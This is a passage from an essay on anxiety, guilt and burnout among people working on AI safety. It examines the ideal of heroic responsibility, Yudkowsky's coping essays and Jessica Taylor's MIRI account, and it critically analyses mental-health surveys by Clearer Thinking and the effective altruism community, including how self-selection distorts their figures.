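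This parent feels dread but no duty to prevent the catastrophe, and the guilt in the comment is about having had children. One comment is weak evidence, but the fear of nuclear war is a much larger example. Spencer Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that people in the early 1960s were deeply afraid, with good reason, that a nuclear war would destroy the world. Very few of them could have thought it was their job to stop one. So some of the doom-related anxiety in AI safety would exist even without the ideal of heroic responsibility.

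Fear and duty are easy to confuse because our researcher feels both at once. If astronomers told her that an asteroid had a 20% chance of destroying the Earth next year, and that nobody could deflect it, she would be terrified but have nothing to feel guilty about. A night watchman on a quiet building site can take his duty seriously for years without being frightened.

Some respondents to the survey by Greenberg's team said their anxiety went down once they started working on the problem. A couple of them complained that a question about how hard the work had been on their mental health didn't let them say it had helped. Greenberg thinks feeling able to do something worthwhile is a critical part of hope. He compares this with behavioural activation, an effective treatment for depression in which people go back to activities they used to value without first deciding whether anything matters.

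The survey reached people who work on these problems, so it could easily have missed those who became more frightened and left. The relief also seems to come from doing something, which doesn't require taking responsibility for the result. Someone who spends one evening a month writing to politicians about AI may get much of the same benefit and can stop thinking about it once she has posted the letter.

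### Why looking away feels like negligence

Strong emotions usually come and go. Greenberg gives the example of someone grieving a loved one. Three or four days after the death, she may eat breakfast without thinking about it, then be overwhelmed by sadness in the afternoon. He thinks this is useful because a person who felt the full grief all the time couldn't do anything else.

Our researcher's fear would probably come and go too, if she let it. Suppose she spends a Sunday with her sister's children and realises that she hasn't thought about AI for three hours. She might be grateful for the break if she were only frightened, but she holds herself responsible for whether these children grow up, so she feels she has neglected her duty. She checks her phone for what she has missed, and the fear comes back.

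Her friends can have the same effect on her. An organiser at PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, described an impulse to keep the urgency in mind at all times, as if refusing to live a normal life were a way of fighting the threat. The organiser came to see this as a delusion, but found that when people give it up, their allies pull them back in because those allies mistake a constant sense of urgency for seriousness.

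Some people also have a considered reason to keep thinking about catastrophe. One writer, who has a small daughter and expects AI to destroy everyone within a decade or two, believes that nearly everybody on Earth thinks about this prospect too little. The writer would rather think about it too much, and accepts that this will hurt. This is admirable, but it confuses believing something with thinking about it. Our researcher gains something from studying a forecast if she changes her job as a result, but going over it again the next night, with no decision to make, only frightens her and doesn't make anyone else think about it more.

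Rodriguez told Greenberg that she was still drawn to the idea that fear is the correct response to problems this big. Greenberg asked her what the fear was for. He said that constant vigilance prepares a person for drastic action, but staying in that state is bad for the body and can even disturb digestion. He described a thought experiment from David Burns, who helped popularise cognitive behavioural therapy. Burns had noticed that patients sometimes resist treatment because they think the therapist wants to eliminate their fear entirely, which seems wrong to them. So he asks them to imagine a magic dial that controls their fear and to say where they would set it. Rodriguez would turn hers down a long way, but not to zero.

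The dial suits someone with a strong sense of duty because she can ask how much fear would help, and turn her fear down without deciding that extinction matters less. A commenter on Ivanov's post argued more bluntly that worrying doesn't help anyone achieve any goal, however grand, so people who aren't currently working on AI safety aren't supposed to be worrying about it either. That is mostly right, but a scrupulous reader could treat it as another rule and become anxious whenever she broke it by worrying.

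### Checking the news

Therapists had told Rodriguez that some of these people compulsively monitor news sites and X. She guessed that watching a danger approach feels safer than being surprised by it. Greenberg agreed, and recalled how people constantly followed any source of information early in the COVID pandemic.

So much exposure to frightening news may not make people less afraid of it, even though people generally become less afraid of things they face repeatedly. Greenberg explained why by describing a friend who is extremely afraid of flying but flies regularly. The friend constantly checks the weather reports, flies if the weather is perfect, and cancels or finds another way to travel if it looks doubtful. After many safe flights, he has learned only that flying is safe if he checks the weather all the time and it turns out to be perfect, so he has to keep checking.

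Like someone who keeps going back to check the stove, our researcher may come to depend on checking AI news. She reads about a new model at midnight, decides it won't end the world, and can then sleep. This teaches her that she has to check before sleeping, so the next night she can't sleep until she does.

Rodriguez raised the objection that flying really is safe and AI may not be. She answered that tracking every update doesn't make anyone safer. Pilots have to check the weather too, but they do it at set times and change the flight plan if they need to. Greenberg's friend can at least cancel his ticket, while our researcher usually can't do anything about what she reads. But if she feels responsible for how AI turns out, she will feel that she has to check, as a pilot does.

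Greenberg also guessed that at least 97% of the time, people who check an article are only reminded of a danger they already knew about. If our researcher checks 20 times a day, fewer than one of those checks tells her anything new. If she checked once each evening, she would learn the same things at most a day late. A day's delay would sometimes matter, for example if she had to brief a minister on a model released that morning, but she can ask a colleague to call her when something like that happens.

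Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. He recommends that people in AI, who have to keep up with more, choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. He compares this with keeping a to-do list, which lets people stop going over tasks in their heads once they trust that every task is on it. People who trust their sources can likewise stop watching for disasters between readings. He also suggests replacing the scrolling with something restful, such as a walk or a call with a friend, rather than with more work.

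This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the example of one nervous flyer and what psychologists know about other anxieties. Anxiety may lead people to check the news more without the checking making them more anxious. Anyone who wants to test this on themselves can limit their checking to once a day for a month and see whether they sleep better.

### Ivanov's six patterns

Ivanov illustrates his six patterns with short stories. One is about an engineer he calls Alex, who works at a startup focused on ageing. Alex expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, either to destroy humanity or to create a utopia in which nobody ages. Either way his job seems pointless to him, so he quits. He also wonders whether he should invest, exercise or floss.

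Alex isn't involved in AI safety, and his distress comes only from the forecast. His reasoning for not flossing works only if doom and utopia are the only possibilities. If he sees even a one-in-ten chance of growing old in a world much like this one, he should floss. Ivanov says that nobody knows what the world will look like after AGI and that all predictions are wild speculation. But Alex could accept this, floss every night, and still feel that nothing matters. Ivanov considers Alex's problem a worse version of an old one, that life has no ultimate meaning, and thinks he has to rediscover meaning despite that.

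Bella is anxious and has recently become interested in AI safety. She doesn't know whether there is a year left or five, and feels she can do nothing about it. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her feel misunderstood and more anxious. Greenberg warns against this mistake. Asking a patient to weigh the evidence may help if she assumes a friend dislikes her when he hasn't texted back, but it doesn't help someone who has spent months weighing the evidence about AI and still thinks the danger is real.

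Duty plays a larger part for Dmitry, a student who thinks about AI safety all the time, burns out and becomes depressed because he can't work on it. Ezra wants to work on it too, but every organisation he applies to rejects him, so he takes an ordinary job to pay his bills and feels sad about it. If he accepted Harry's rule, he would still be responsible for the outcome, with even less power over it. Chang studies how AI models work internally and constantly checks what AI safety influencers post on Twitter. He feels alienated when his family is only mildly curious about alignment at his aunt's birthday party. Francesca, an academic computer scientist, finds the arguments for existential risk solid, but wonders if she is overreacting because many leading researchers aren't worried. She needn't treat that doubt as a symptom, since disagreement among experts is a reason to be less sure.

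These stories are a clinician's impressions. Ivanov doesn't say how many clients they are based on, and people who go to a therapist are usually troubled already. One reader who wasn't involved in AI safety reported having all six problems. Ivanov answered that the problems aren't unique to the field, but that his clients who work on AI safety have them far more often than his other clients do. That comparison is some evidence, although someone who dreads AI has a particular reason to choose a therapist who writes about it.

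### Jessica Taylor's account

People can also come to fear their own conduct. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described her time there in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021; CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality). In early 2017, leaders at both organisations began to expect human-level AI sooner than they had before, and MIRI became very secretive. Taylor says people told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, and discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when it would arrive. She kept noticing ways other people weren't up to solving alignment, until it seemed "uniquely my job to solve the problem." That October she had a psychotic break in which she believed she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed significant parts of the world.

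The break also involved psychedelic drugs and days of lost sleep, and people disagreed publicly about its cause. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that Taylor had left out the influence of a separate social circle, which he said encouraged drug use and distrust of MIRI. He later added that the man he had named as its leader disputed this, and that they were still working out the details. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor wrote that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with this man, and that he accounted for a small minority of the influences on her. She still said that MIRI had made her feel potentially responsible for astronomical amounts of harm. Soares, who had worked with her there, believed she was reporting her memories truthfully but thought she had misconstrued some of their conversations.

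We can't tell from the exchange how much the sense of responsibility contributed. Psychosis is also very different from lasting anxiety, and Taylor says that most people around the two organisations didn't have psychotic breaks. But she describes a belief that could frighten people who never become so ill. Someone who believes that her own blog post could help destroy the world has to fear herself as well as AI companies, and turning off the news won't relieve her fear of herself.

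### Dignity, outs and the long war

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, but most of the post was serious. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a critical reply, summarises it in three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible way to do it; the right thing to do is maximise the log odds of survival; and the way to do that is to adopt a mindset of dying with dignity.

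If $p$ is the probability that humanity survives, then

$$\text{log odds}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Raising the probability from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log odds, while raising it from 33.3% to 50% adds about 0.69. In plain probability, the second gain is almost 17 times as large. If our researcher knows how each of her options would change the probability, both measures rank them in the same order, since log odds rise whenever the probability does. But log odds make gains at low probabilities look much bigger. This could comfort someone who expects to fail, because she can do well by this measure even if everyone dies. Under Yudkowsky's 2008 advice to win or fail, she would get no credit for those gains if she failed.

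Not everyone found the post comforting. One reader said it had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on how to cope. In the critical reply, the writer accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument but rejects the third, because the framing was demotivating and depressing for them and therefore unlikely to help them improve the odds. The writer recognised that other people's minds work differently. The alternative in the title comes from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. The player acts as though she will draw that card, because otherwise nothing she does will matter.

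Rodriguez handles her fear in much the same way. She lets herself feel sad about the possible worlds in which nobody could have prevented extinction, then acts as though she lives in one where her work could make a difference. The risk is that acting as if she could win turns into believing she probably will. The writer with the small daughter worries about people who put their chances at 3% but feel in their gut that the odds are much higher. Aiming for dignity has an advantage for them, because they can realistically expect to improve the odds a little and don't have to fool themselves to stay motivated.

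That writer accepts the feelings without accepting the situation. In the writer's view, one may get rid of a painful emotion by changing the world or correcting a mistaken belief, but not by believing something because it is comforting. Otherwise the emotion can stay while one enjoys a good meal or an afternoon with one's child. Greenberg recommends a similar acceptance, using the example of a patient who will probably die within a year. She can stop telling herself that this can't be happening and still do everything that might save her.

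For people who can think of nothing but doom, the same writer suggests exposure and response prevention, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder in which patients face a frightening thought without performing the ritual that relieves it. Our researcher might read one grim forecast and then leave her phone in another room so she can't keep checking. This is good advice for a compulsive checker, but it is hard to reconcile with the writer's resolution to look at doom more than is comfortable. Looking may be the researcher's ritual if she does it to avoid feeling negligent.

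The PauseAI US organiser wants people to settle in for a long war and live good lives while they fight it. The organiser suspects that many activists keep repeating a three-year forecast because they can bear anything if they will have either won or died by then. Some get frustrated that protests grow slowly and hope for a viral video instead. They then accuse the organiser of not taking the problem seriously because the organiser's plan takes three to six years.

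One reader asked if this meant that nobody should work on the possibility that AI arrives very soon. The reply was to ask whether the people worried about this are working on it, or just panicking and talking themselves out of longer projects. That is a fair question to ask the activists with the viral video, but it doesn't answer the objection. A researcher who tests a model a month before its release is doing urgent work that may matter a great deal, and she will probably do it better if she isn't panicking.

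### "It's not about me"

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), Yudkowsky writes that when journalists ask how he is coping with the end of the world, he usually tells them that he has a great distaste for drama and remembers that it's not about him. The essay then explains three methods of staying sane, which he expects almost nobody to be able to copy.

The first is to see that going mad as the world ends is a cliché. He wouldn't write such a character as an author, and he refuses to be one. The third is simply to decide to stay sane. He thinks people who keep telling themselves that a breakdown would be natural are writing a script they may later follow. He isn't recommending that they lie to themselves about what will happen. When he gets out of bed by picturing himself doing it, he regards the picture as a plan, though it feels like a prediction.

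The second method bears most directly on heroic responsibility. Yudkowsky describes someone who thought they were going to build AGI, talked to him, and then agonised about having almost destroyed the world. They had been nowhere near building it, but he thinks agonising would have been a mistake even if they had been close, because the story would still be about the world and not their guilt. He sympathises with President Truman's anger at the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who Yudkowsky thinks tried to make nuclear weapons be about his own remorse. Yudkowsky applies the same standard to his own attempt, as a teenager, to speed up the development of self-improving AI, which he now considers a mistake. He reviewed what he had done wrong and changed his policies, but made no great show of regret.

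He also sets limits on the advice. He says that someone who does crazy things because of a problem with their brain chemistry should probably take medication if it works, and that he has no simple way to switch off suffering, which he compares to the pain of a hand on a hot stove. His three methods are therefore mostly about how to behave, and Bella could follow them all and still be frightened every night.

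Raymond Arnold, who had asked Yudkowsky to write the essay, said such advice had helped him notice that he could choose not to be melodramatic. Others thought the advice left out the hard part. One commenter argued that people whose sense of meaning depended on the world outlasting them wouldn't know what a sane response would be. Someone replied that such people could start with a base plan of staying still and dying quietly, and replace it with anything better they could think of. That plan is better than panicking, but it is unlikely to help Alex much. Another commenter thought that refusing to flail was a much lower standard than sanity, and that Yudkowsky's contempt for journalists might have lost him a chance to influence one who was sincerely interested.

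### Whether the advice fits "it's always your fault"

Harry and the Yudkowsky of 2025 both want people to stop examining their own record and look at the world. Harry's speech seems to contradict Yudkowsky's advice, because if extinction is my fault, then it is about me. But in that scene Harry complains that Hermione cares too much about whether she is to blame and too little about whether the other girls are safe. Yudkowsky's response to his teenage mistake shows how this can work in practice. He took responsibility by changing what he did, and then went back to work.

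This works if responsibility is about what a person will do next, as some of the novel's early readers thought, but much less well if Harry means fault literally. People who are at fault for something terrible ordinarily ought to feel remorse, so it would be strange to tell someone that eight billion deaths will be her fault and then dismiss her distress. The ideal also invites her to think of herself as a heroine, which makes it hard for her to believe that the story isn't about her. Even in Yudkowsky's first method, she chooses what kind of character to be.

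When our researcher lies awake, she is afraid that everyone will die and that it will be her fault. "It's not about me" is a good answer to the fear of being at fault, and accepting it would mean giving up the part of Harry's speech that frightens her most. She would still be afraid that everyone will die, as is the parent who never had any part in the work.

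## What the surveys found and what they can show

Nobody knows how many people in AI safety lie awake like this, or how many feel guilty about taking an evening off. In the latest survey of such problems, the 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg's team at Clearer Thinking, more than half the respondents reported burnout, and similar shares reported guilt and anxiety. The numbers are worrying, but they come from a small group of volunteers who knew what the survey was about, some of whom worked on animal welfare or other causes unrelated to AI.

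### The 2026 survey

Clearer Thinking posted an invitation on the EA Forum for people who were working, or had worked, on "high-impact problems" such as existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare and global health. The anonymous survey took about five minutes, or up to fifteen to answer everything. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that each question got about 60 to 110 responses, because some questions were optional and some people quit partway through. A summary of the interview, Rodriguez's *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (2026), gives the number of responses as about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

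The team gave them a list of psychological challenges and asked which ones they faced. The median respondent chose six. The most common was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for one's job (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%), and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer chose loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), and trouble with other people (28%). About half (52%) said these challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

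Greenberg said that very few respondents seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. This surprised Luisa Rodriguez, who wondered how so many people could think about leaving if they weren't ill. Greenberg answered that those disorders are particular patterns of suffering, and that people can struggle a great deal without having either. The 59% figure for burnout is also hard to interpret because he was using the word loosely.

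The two most common complaints, trouble switching off and feeling like an imposter, would be familiar to many young lawyers. Only 22% of respondents reported a fear of death, which is surprisingly low for a survey aimed partly at people who expect human extinction. The figure could be much higher among people who work on AI, because a respondent who works on factory farming has no special reason to fear for her own life, but the published results don't separate respondents by cause area. One EA Forum writer used the figures to argue for more mental health support in AI safety, assuming that the AI safety respondents were about as badly off as the rest, or worse, but admitted not having checked.

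### How far the burnout figure could be wrong

Suppose first that Greenberg's team had picked 80 people at random from everyone doing this kind of work. By luck, they could still have picked too many people who were burnt out, or too few. The usual 95% margin of error for a figure of 59% is

$$0.59\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.59\times 0.41}{80}}\approx 0.59\pm 0.11$$

so the true share could easily be anywhere from about 48% to 70%. If 110 people answered the question, the range narrows to about 50 to 68%, and if only 60 did, it widens to about 47 to 71%. A margin this wide makes it impossible to say whether burnout is really more common than guilt, or less common than imposter syndrome.

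A larger problem is that the team didn't pick people at random. The team told invitees that the survey was about psychological challenges, so researchers who were struggling would have had a strong reason to respond, while those who were doing well might have thought they had nothing to contribute.

A small difference in how willing people are to answer can change the result completely. Imagine that 1,000 people see the invitation and that 30% of them are burnt out. If 13% of the burnt-out people answer, that makes 39 responses. If 4% of the other 700 answer, that makes 28. The share of respondents who are burnt out is then

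$$\frac{300\times 0.13}{300\times 0.13+700\times 0.04}=\frac{39}{67}\approx 58\%$$

which is almost exactly what Greenberg found, although the true rate in this example is about half that. Inviting ten times as many people wouldn't help. The sampling error would shrink, and the team would become more confident in the wrong number.

Self-selection could also make the figure too low. People who are badly burnt out may not have the energy for a survey, and those who left the field may no longer read the EA Forum, even though the invitation was open to them. If 800 of the 1,000 were burnt out and only 5% of them answered, while 14% of the other 200 did, 40 of the 68 respondents, or 59%, would be burnt out. I have invented all these response rates, but nothing published about the survey rules them out. The same result is therefore compatible with a true rate of 30% or 80%.

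The survey can establish that the problem exists. If 80 people answered, about 47 had some experience of burnout and about 45 felt guilt. That is reason enough to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that most people in AI safety are burnt out.

The low number of apparent disorders is a little more informative. If distressed people were more likely to answer, disorders should be more common among respondents than in the field as a whole, so finding few would be reassuring. This reasoning fails if the people with the worst depression didn't answer.

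### Earlier surveys of mental health in EA

Effective altruists had been surveying their own mental health for years before this. The first survey, which several members of EA Spain helped run, was published in 2019 and had 303 respondents. It asked about diagnoses, suspected conditions, access to treatment, and hours of work lost in the previous two weeks. Of the respondents, 45% had been diagnosed with at least one mental disorder, and 71% either had a diagnosis or thought they had a disorder.

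The analysts compared this with estimates for whole countries, none of which was above about 25%. The comparison is rough, because the country estimates probably count people who are ill in a given year, while the survey counted anyone who had ever had a diagnosis. The analysts concluded that there was some selection effect, but they couldn't tell which kind. Effective altruism might attract people with mental health problems, or effective altruists with those problems might have been more likely to take the survey.

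They also looked at whether people more involved in the movement had worse mental health. They made twenty comparisons between measures of involvement, such as going to meetings and donating to recommended charities, and measures of mental illness. Most pointed towards slightly better mental health among the more involved, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that the movement makes people ill. However, people who become depressed may stop going to meetings, which would make those who still go look healthier even if the meetings did them no good.

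The second survey, in 2021, had 352 respondents. This time the organisers wanted to know what help people needed, so they aimed the survey at those who were already struggling. They excluded four people who weren't struggling and had answered before the intended audience was clear. Of the 322 people who said what they could use support with, 66% chose anxiety, 60% depression, 49% burnout and 9% obsessive-compulsive disorder. Because respondents were selected this way, these figures can't show how common the problems are in the movement. The organisers also didn't ask how many of those who chose obsessive-compulsive disorder had scrupulosity.

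The 2021 survey didn't list guilt as an option, and at most seven of the 322 respondents wrote it in under "other". The 2026 survey listed it as a challenge, and 56% reported it. The surveys asked different people different questions, and many people who feel guilt wouldn't think of it as something they need support with. Even so, a gap this large suggests that people often don't mention guilt until somebody asks. The organisers of the 2021 survey noticed the omission and recommended asking directly about guilt, shame and perfectionism in future.

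A third survey, published in 2023, was open to anyone who wanted to improve or maintain their mental health or productivity. Just under 190 people took part. Their most common difficulties were with concentration (55%), productivity (36%) and procrastination (34%). On average, they had worked nearly 15 hours a week less than they had planned. Yet 58% rated their mental health as good or better. Their average life satisfaction was 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.3 in the European Union in 2018. The organisers had advertised heavily in groups interested in mental health and productivity, and they warned against using the results to estimate how common anything was in the movement.

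### Whether EA improves people's mental health

The analysis of the 2019 survey had suggested avoiding the selection problem by adding a question about mental health to the EA Survey, the movement's large regular survey. People take that survey for reasons unrelated to their mental health, so distressed people would have no special reason to answer.

*EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) asked respondents whether their experiences with EA, its ideas and its community had made their mental health better or worse. It had 3,567 respondents, many times more than any of the surveys devoted to mental health. 36.8% said better, 16.4% said worse, and 36.0% said about the same. Only 2.8% said much worse. The 2024 survey gave similar results, with 36.9% better, 14.3% worse and 39.4% about the same.

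These results look much more positive than Greenberg's, but the two are compatible because the surveys had different questions. EA Survey respondents judged the movement's overall effect on them, while Greenberg's respondents reported which problems they had. A researcher who burned out last year may also have met her closest friends through EA, so she could truthfully report burnout in Greenberg's survey and better mental health in the EA Survey.

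People find it hard to judge EA's overall effect on them because they would have to know how they would have felt without it. Someone who joined at 20 and is happier at 27 may credit the movement with a change that came from growing up. The survey also missed most of the people who had left because of bad experiences. When a reader asked what a normal result would look like, David Moss replied that there was no clear comparison group, because movements differ so much in who joins them. He thought it more useful to compare the results with what people had expected. By that test, the results should have surprised anyone who expected EA to harm most of its members.

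If everyone who completed the 2022 survey answered the question, the 16.4% who felt worse because of EA would be about 585 people, several times the number who took Greenberg's survey.

In 2022, the most engaged members were more likely than others to say that EA had improved their mental health, and also more likely to say it had harmed it. The 2024 results showed the same pattern. Among highly engaged people, 39.9% reported a benefit and 18.3% reported harm, compared with 32.9% and 8.9% of the less engaged. The average effect was almost the same in both groups. It seems likely that the most engaged also hold the ideal of heroic responsibility most strongly, though nobody has measured this. If they do, and the ideal hurts some people while giving others a purpose, we would expect roughly this pattern. But the explanation could simply be that the more time people spend in any community, the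 more it affects them, for better or worse.

Julia Wise, who works on community health at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, used the 2022 results to argue that EA is good or neutral for most people who engage with it. In *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, she and a colleague suggest that this is partly because a sense of purpose and belonging to a community are usually good for people. They add that shared values make it easier for members to form friendships, and that members tend to want one another to succeed because they are working towards the same goals. The colleague also found people in EA much more open about their mental health than people in the colleague's previous fields of academia, teaching and climate activism.

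They also suggest that EA can reduce how much a person feels responsible for, because it encourages people to choose the problems where they can do the most good and so can free them from worrying about the others. Someone who used to worry about every flight and every plastic bag may worry less once she has decided to work on something else. This is a relief for a person who feels responsible for everything, but the relief is smaller if the problem she chooses is human extinction.

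Wise and her colleague also list ways EA may be bad for people. Working on high-stakes projects can be a heavy burden, a culture of achievement can make people feel inadequate, and moral philosophy can turn everyday decisions into dilemmas. They concede that, as far as they know, nobody has compared effective altruists with similar people outside the movement. Other members think the movement's ideas are themselves bad for people, and one has argued on the EA Forum that some of the harm can't be fixed without changing the philosophy.

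Neither round of the EA Survey settles this for AI safety, because the respondents include people who give a tenth of their salary to malaria charities and rarely think about AI. Moss checked the 2022 results for differences between people focused on the long-term future and people focused on nearer problems, and found nothing significant. That is mildly reassuring, but people focused on the long-term future are a much broader group than people who work in AI safety.

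### The subject or the job

If high rates of distress in AI safety are real, they could come from the subject or from ordinary features of the jobs. The psychotherapist Igor Ivanov attributes his clients' problems to the subject, writing in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* that it "is not an ordinary field to work in." When Greenberg's figures appeared on the EA Forum in 2026, Zsolt Kelly Bene, a commenter who doesn't work in AI safety, questioned this explanation, comparing the figures with studies of PhD students and other early-career academics, who are also young, ambitious and bad at switching off from work.

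| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble leaving work behind | 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Feeling like an imposter | 60% | 42% had such thoughts frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% or 39% had symptoms of a disorder, depending on the study |
| Depression | 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% or 27% had symptoms of a disorder, depending on the study |
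| Loneliness | 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% were severely or very severely lonely |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health concerns |

An AI chatbot found the academic figures, which come from several studies of different groups. The loneliness study, for example, covered 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin during the COVID pandemic. The two columns rarely measure the same thing. Ticking "anxiety or worry" on a list is much easier than scoring above a clinical threshold on a questionnaire. On clinical measures, Greenberg's respondents may have been better off than the academics, since he said that very few of them seemed to have a disorder. The table can't show that AI safety is a few points better or worse than a PhD, but it does suggest that figures of about this size can occur in a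 field where nobody fears the end of the world.

Zsolt Kelly Bene accepted that the subject probably explains some of the distress, but called this explanation romantic and flattering. It is nicer to believe that you are losing sleep over the fate of humanity than over a contract that ends in March. People who hold heroic responsibility have particular reason to be wary of this explanation, since they may prefer one that makes them heroes, though a flattering explanation can still be true.

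Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison. Academia is notorious for poor mental health, and it has low pay, too many PhDs for the available posts and little job security. AI safety is comparatively well funded and, in this commenter's view, free of those problems. If people in AI safety are just as distressed, something else must be the cause, and the strain of working on catastrophic risks is an obvious candidate.

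The logic is sound, but the argument depends on AI safety jobs being secure, and Zsolt Kelly Bene replied with evidence that many of them aren't. Nobody seems to have published a proper count of how many people in the field have permanent jobs. A 2025 estimate counted the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, which probably leaves out a few thousand people elsewhere. People who run training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because most fellowships last only a few months. If the average were three months, there would be about 500 to 625 fellows at any one time, which is still a large group of people who would soon need another job.

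Some people go from one temporary position to the next. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine fairly advanced fellowships, 21.5% had also done another of the nine. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has more recently accepted 4 to 7%. At one time, 63% of its alumni had applied for funding to continue as independent researchers straight after the programme. MATS followed up one group of 18 people five months after their funded extension ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three were at established organisations and three were unemployed. The group is far too small to give a reliable unemployment rate, but MATS attributed the result partly to a shortage of jobs relative to the number of interested researchers.

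Postdoctoral researchers also move between temporary posts, but those usually last for years, so new AI safety researchers may have even less security, though they may earn more because some fellowships pay well. Senior researchers with permanent jobs and good salaries don't face this insecurity, so the second commenter may be right about them but wrong about the people trying to join them. The published results of Greenberg's survey don't show how many respondents were in each group.

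Another survey covered only AI safety, in Australia and New Zealand. A local organiser interviewed 35 people and then surveyed 37, of whom 17 already worked in the field and 20 hoped to. They rated a lack of well-paid local jobs (3.11 out of 5) and a lack of mentors (3.03) as the biggest things holding them back. Of the 36 who answered a question about loneliness, 26 had felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing an AI safety career. 83% had at least sometimes experienced self-doubt, low confidence or fear of failure.

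That last figure includes people who answered "sometimes", as most people starting any career probably could. The survey is better evidence that job problems are common in AI safety than that they cause the distress. It was about barriers to a career, so its questions covered jobs, training and money, and its list of possible barriers didn't include fear of extinction. Two-thirds of these people sometimes or often feel lonely, but in a region with few AI safety jobs and few colleagues, they might feel lonely whatever they believed about AI.

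Both explanations are probably partly correct. Researchers could separate them by comparing people who have similar contracts but work on different problems, and Greenberg's team may already have enough data to start. If respondents who worked on AI reported much more anxiety than those with equally secure jobs in global health, the subject would be the more likely cause. If the gap was small, job insecurity and other ordinary pressures would look more important. With about 80 responses, though, only a very large gap would show up clearly.

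### The estimate of lost work

In the same EA Forum discussion, the writer who had posted Greenberg's figures asked Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, how much productivity AI safety was losing to mental health problems. It estimated 6 to 7% of the field's output, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between about 3% and 13%. The writer only skimmed its reasoning but found the conclusion plausible, and guessed that the real loss was larger.

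This is a guess, since nobody has measured the output of AI safety, let alone how much of it mental health problems prevent. One can get almost any answer in that range by starting from the 52% who said their effectiveness suffered at least moderately. If each of them loses 12% of her output, and nobody else loses any, the field as a whole loses

$$0.52\times 0.12\approx 6\%$$

If each person in the 52% loses 5%, the total loss is about 3%, and if each loses 25%, it is 13%. The survey doesn't show which is right. The 52% also comes from a self-selected group, so applying it to everyone in the field may already overstate the loss.

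The 2019 survey at least asked its 303 respondents to count hours. Over the previous two weeks, they reported working 16,737 hours and missing 1,758 because of mental health problems, or 9.5% of the hours they would otherwise have worked. But the respondents were effective altruists in general, not just people in AI safety, and had an unusually high rate of diagnoses. A few people who had lost their jobs or couldn't work at all would also have added a lot to the missed hours.

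A commenter raised a different objection to treating the 6 to 7% as waste. People become anxious partly because they believe the stakes are enormous and too few people are working on the problem, but the same belief leads them to change careers and work hard. If that is right, an organisation that removed the belief to recover the missing 6% might lose some of the other 94% as well. It would have to reduce the distress without weakening people's reasons for working.

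### The question nobody asked

None of these surveys' published results is about heroic responsibility. The 2019 questionnaire covered diagnoses, treatment and lost hours. The 2021 survey asked what kind of help people wanted. The 2023 survey came a little closer by asking whether people felt they lived up to their values, but a person can have demanding values without thinking that whatever happens is her fault. The EA Survey asked about the effects of the whole movement. Greenberg's published results include guilt, but not what people felt guilty about or how much responsibility they thought they had.

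The 56% who reported guilt don't necessarily hold the ideal, since they might feel guilty about something else, such as neglecting their children, earning more than their friends or eating dairy. Others may hold the ideal firmly and feel no guilt, as Yudkowsky seems to. The surveys therefore can't show how many people in AI safety accept heroic responsibility, or whether those who do are any worse off than their colleagues. The claim that the ideal harms people's wellbeing still rests on personal accounts, therapists' impressions and research about other groups.

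Adding a question to the next small survey probably wouldn't help much. Suppose that 65% of people who hold the ideal have burned out, compared with 55% of those who don't. That difference would be important, but a researcher would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The total, nearly 750, is about two-thirds of the 1,100 full-time staff in the 2025 estimate. With 40 people in each group, the difference would have to be around 22 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance.

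The EA Survey is a better place to ask about heroic responsibility, because it already reaches thousands of people and doesn't recruit them by mentioning distress. People use the term for different things, so the organisers would need to ask respondents whether they agree with at least two statements. One might be "If I do everything I reasonably can and a catastrophe happens anyway, I will have failed in my duty." Another might be "When a problem matters and nobody is fixing it, I look for a way to get it fixed, even if it isn't my job."

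A link between agreeing with the first statement and poor mental health would not by itself show that the belief does harm, because scrupulous people may be drawn to that statement and would have suffered anyway. But if people who agreed only with the second were doing as well as everyone else, while those who agreed with the first were much more often burnt out or consumed by guilt, that would be a reason to suspect that the harm comes from the blame in Harry's speech rather than the willingness to act.

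## Whether the ideal produces better work

Nobody has measured whether people who hold the ideal do better work, either. This matters because defenders of the ideal usually argue that the good it does justifies the personal harm. Our researcher might reasonably put up with guilt and lost sleep if they made extinction noticeably less likely, but she would have no such reason if they made her work worse.

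### The case for more responsibility

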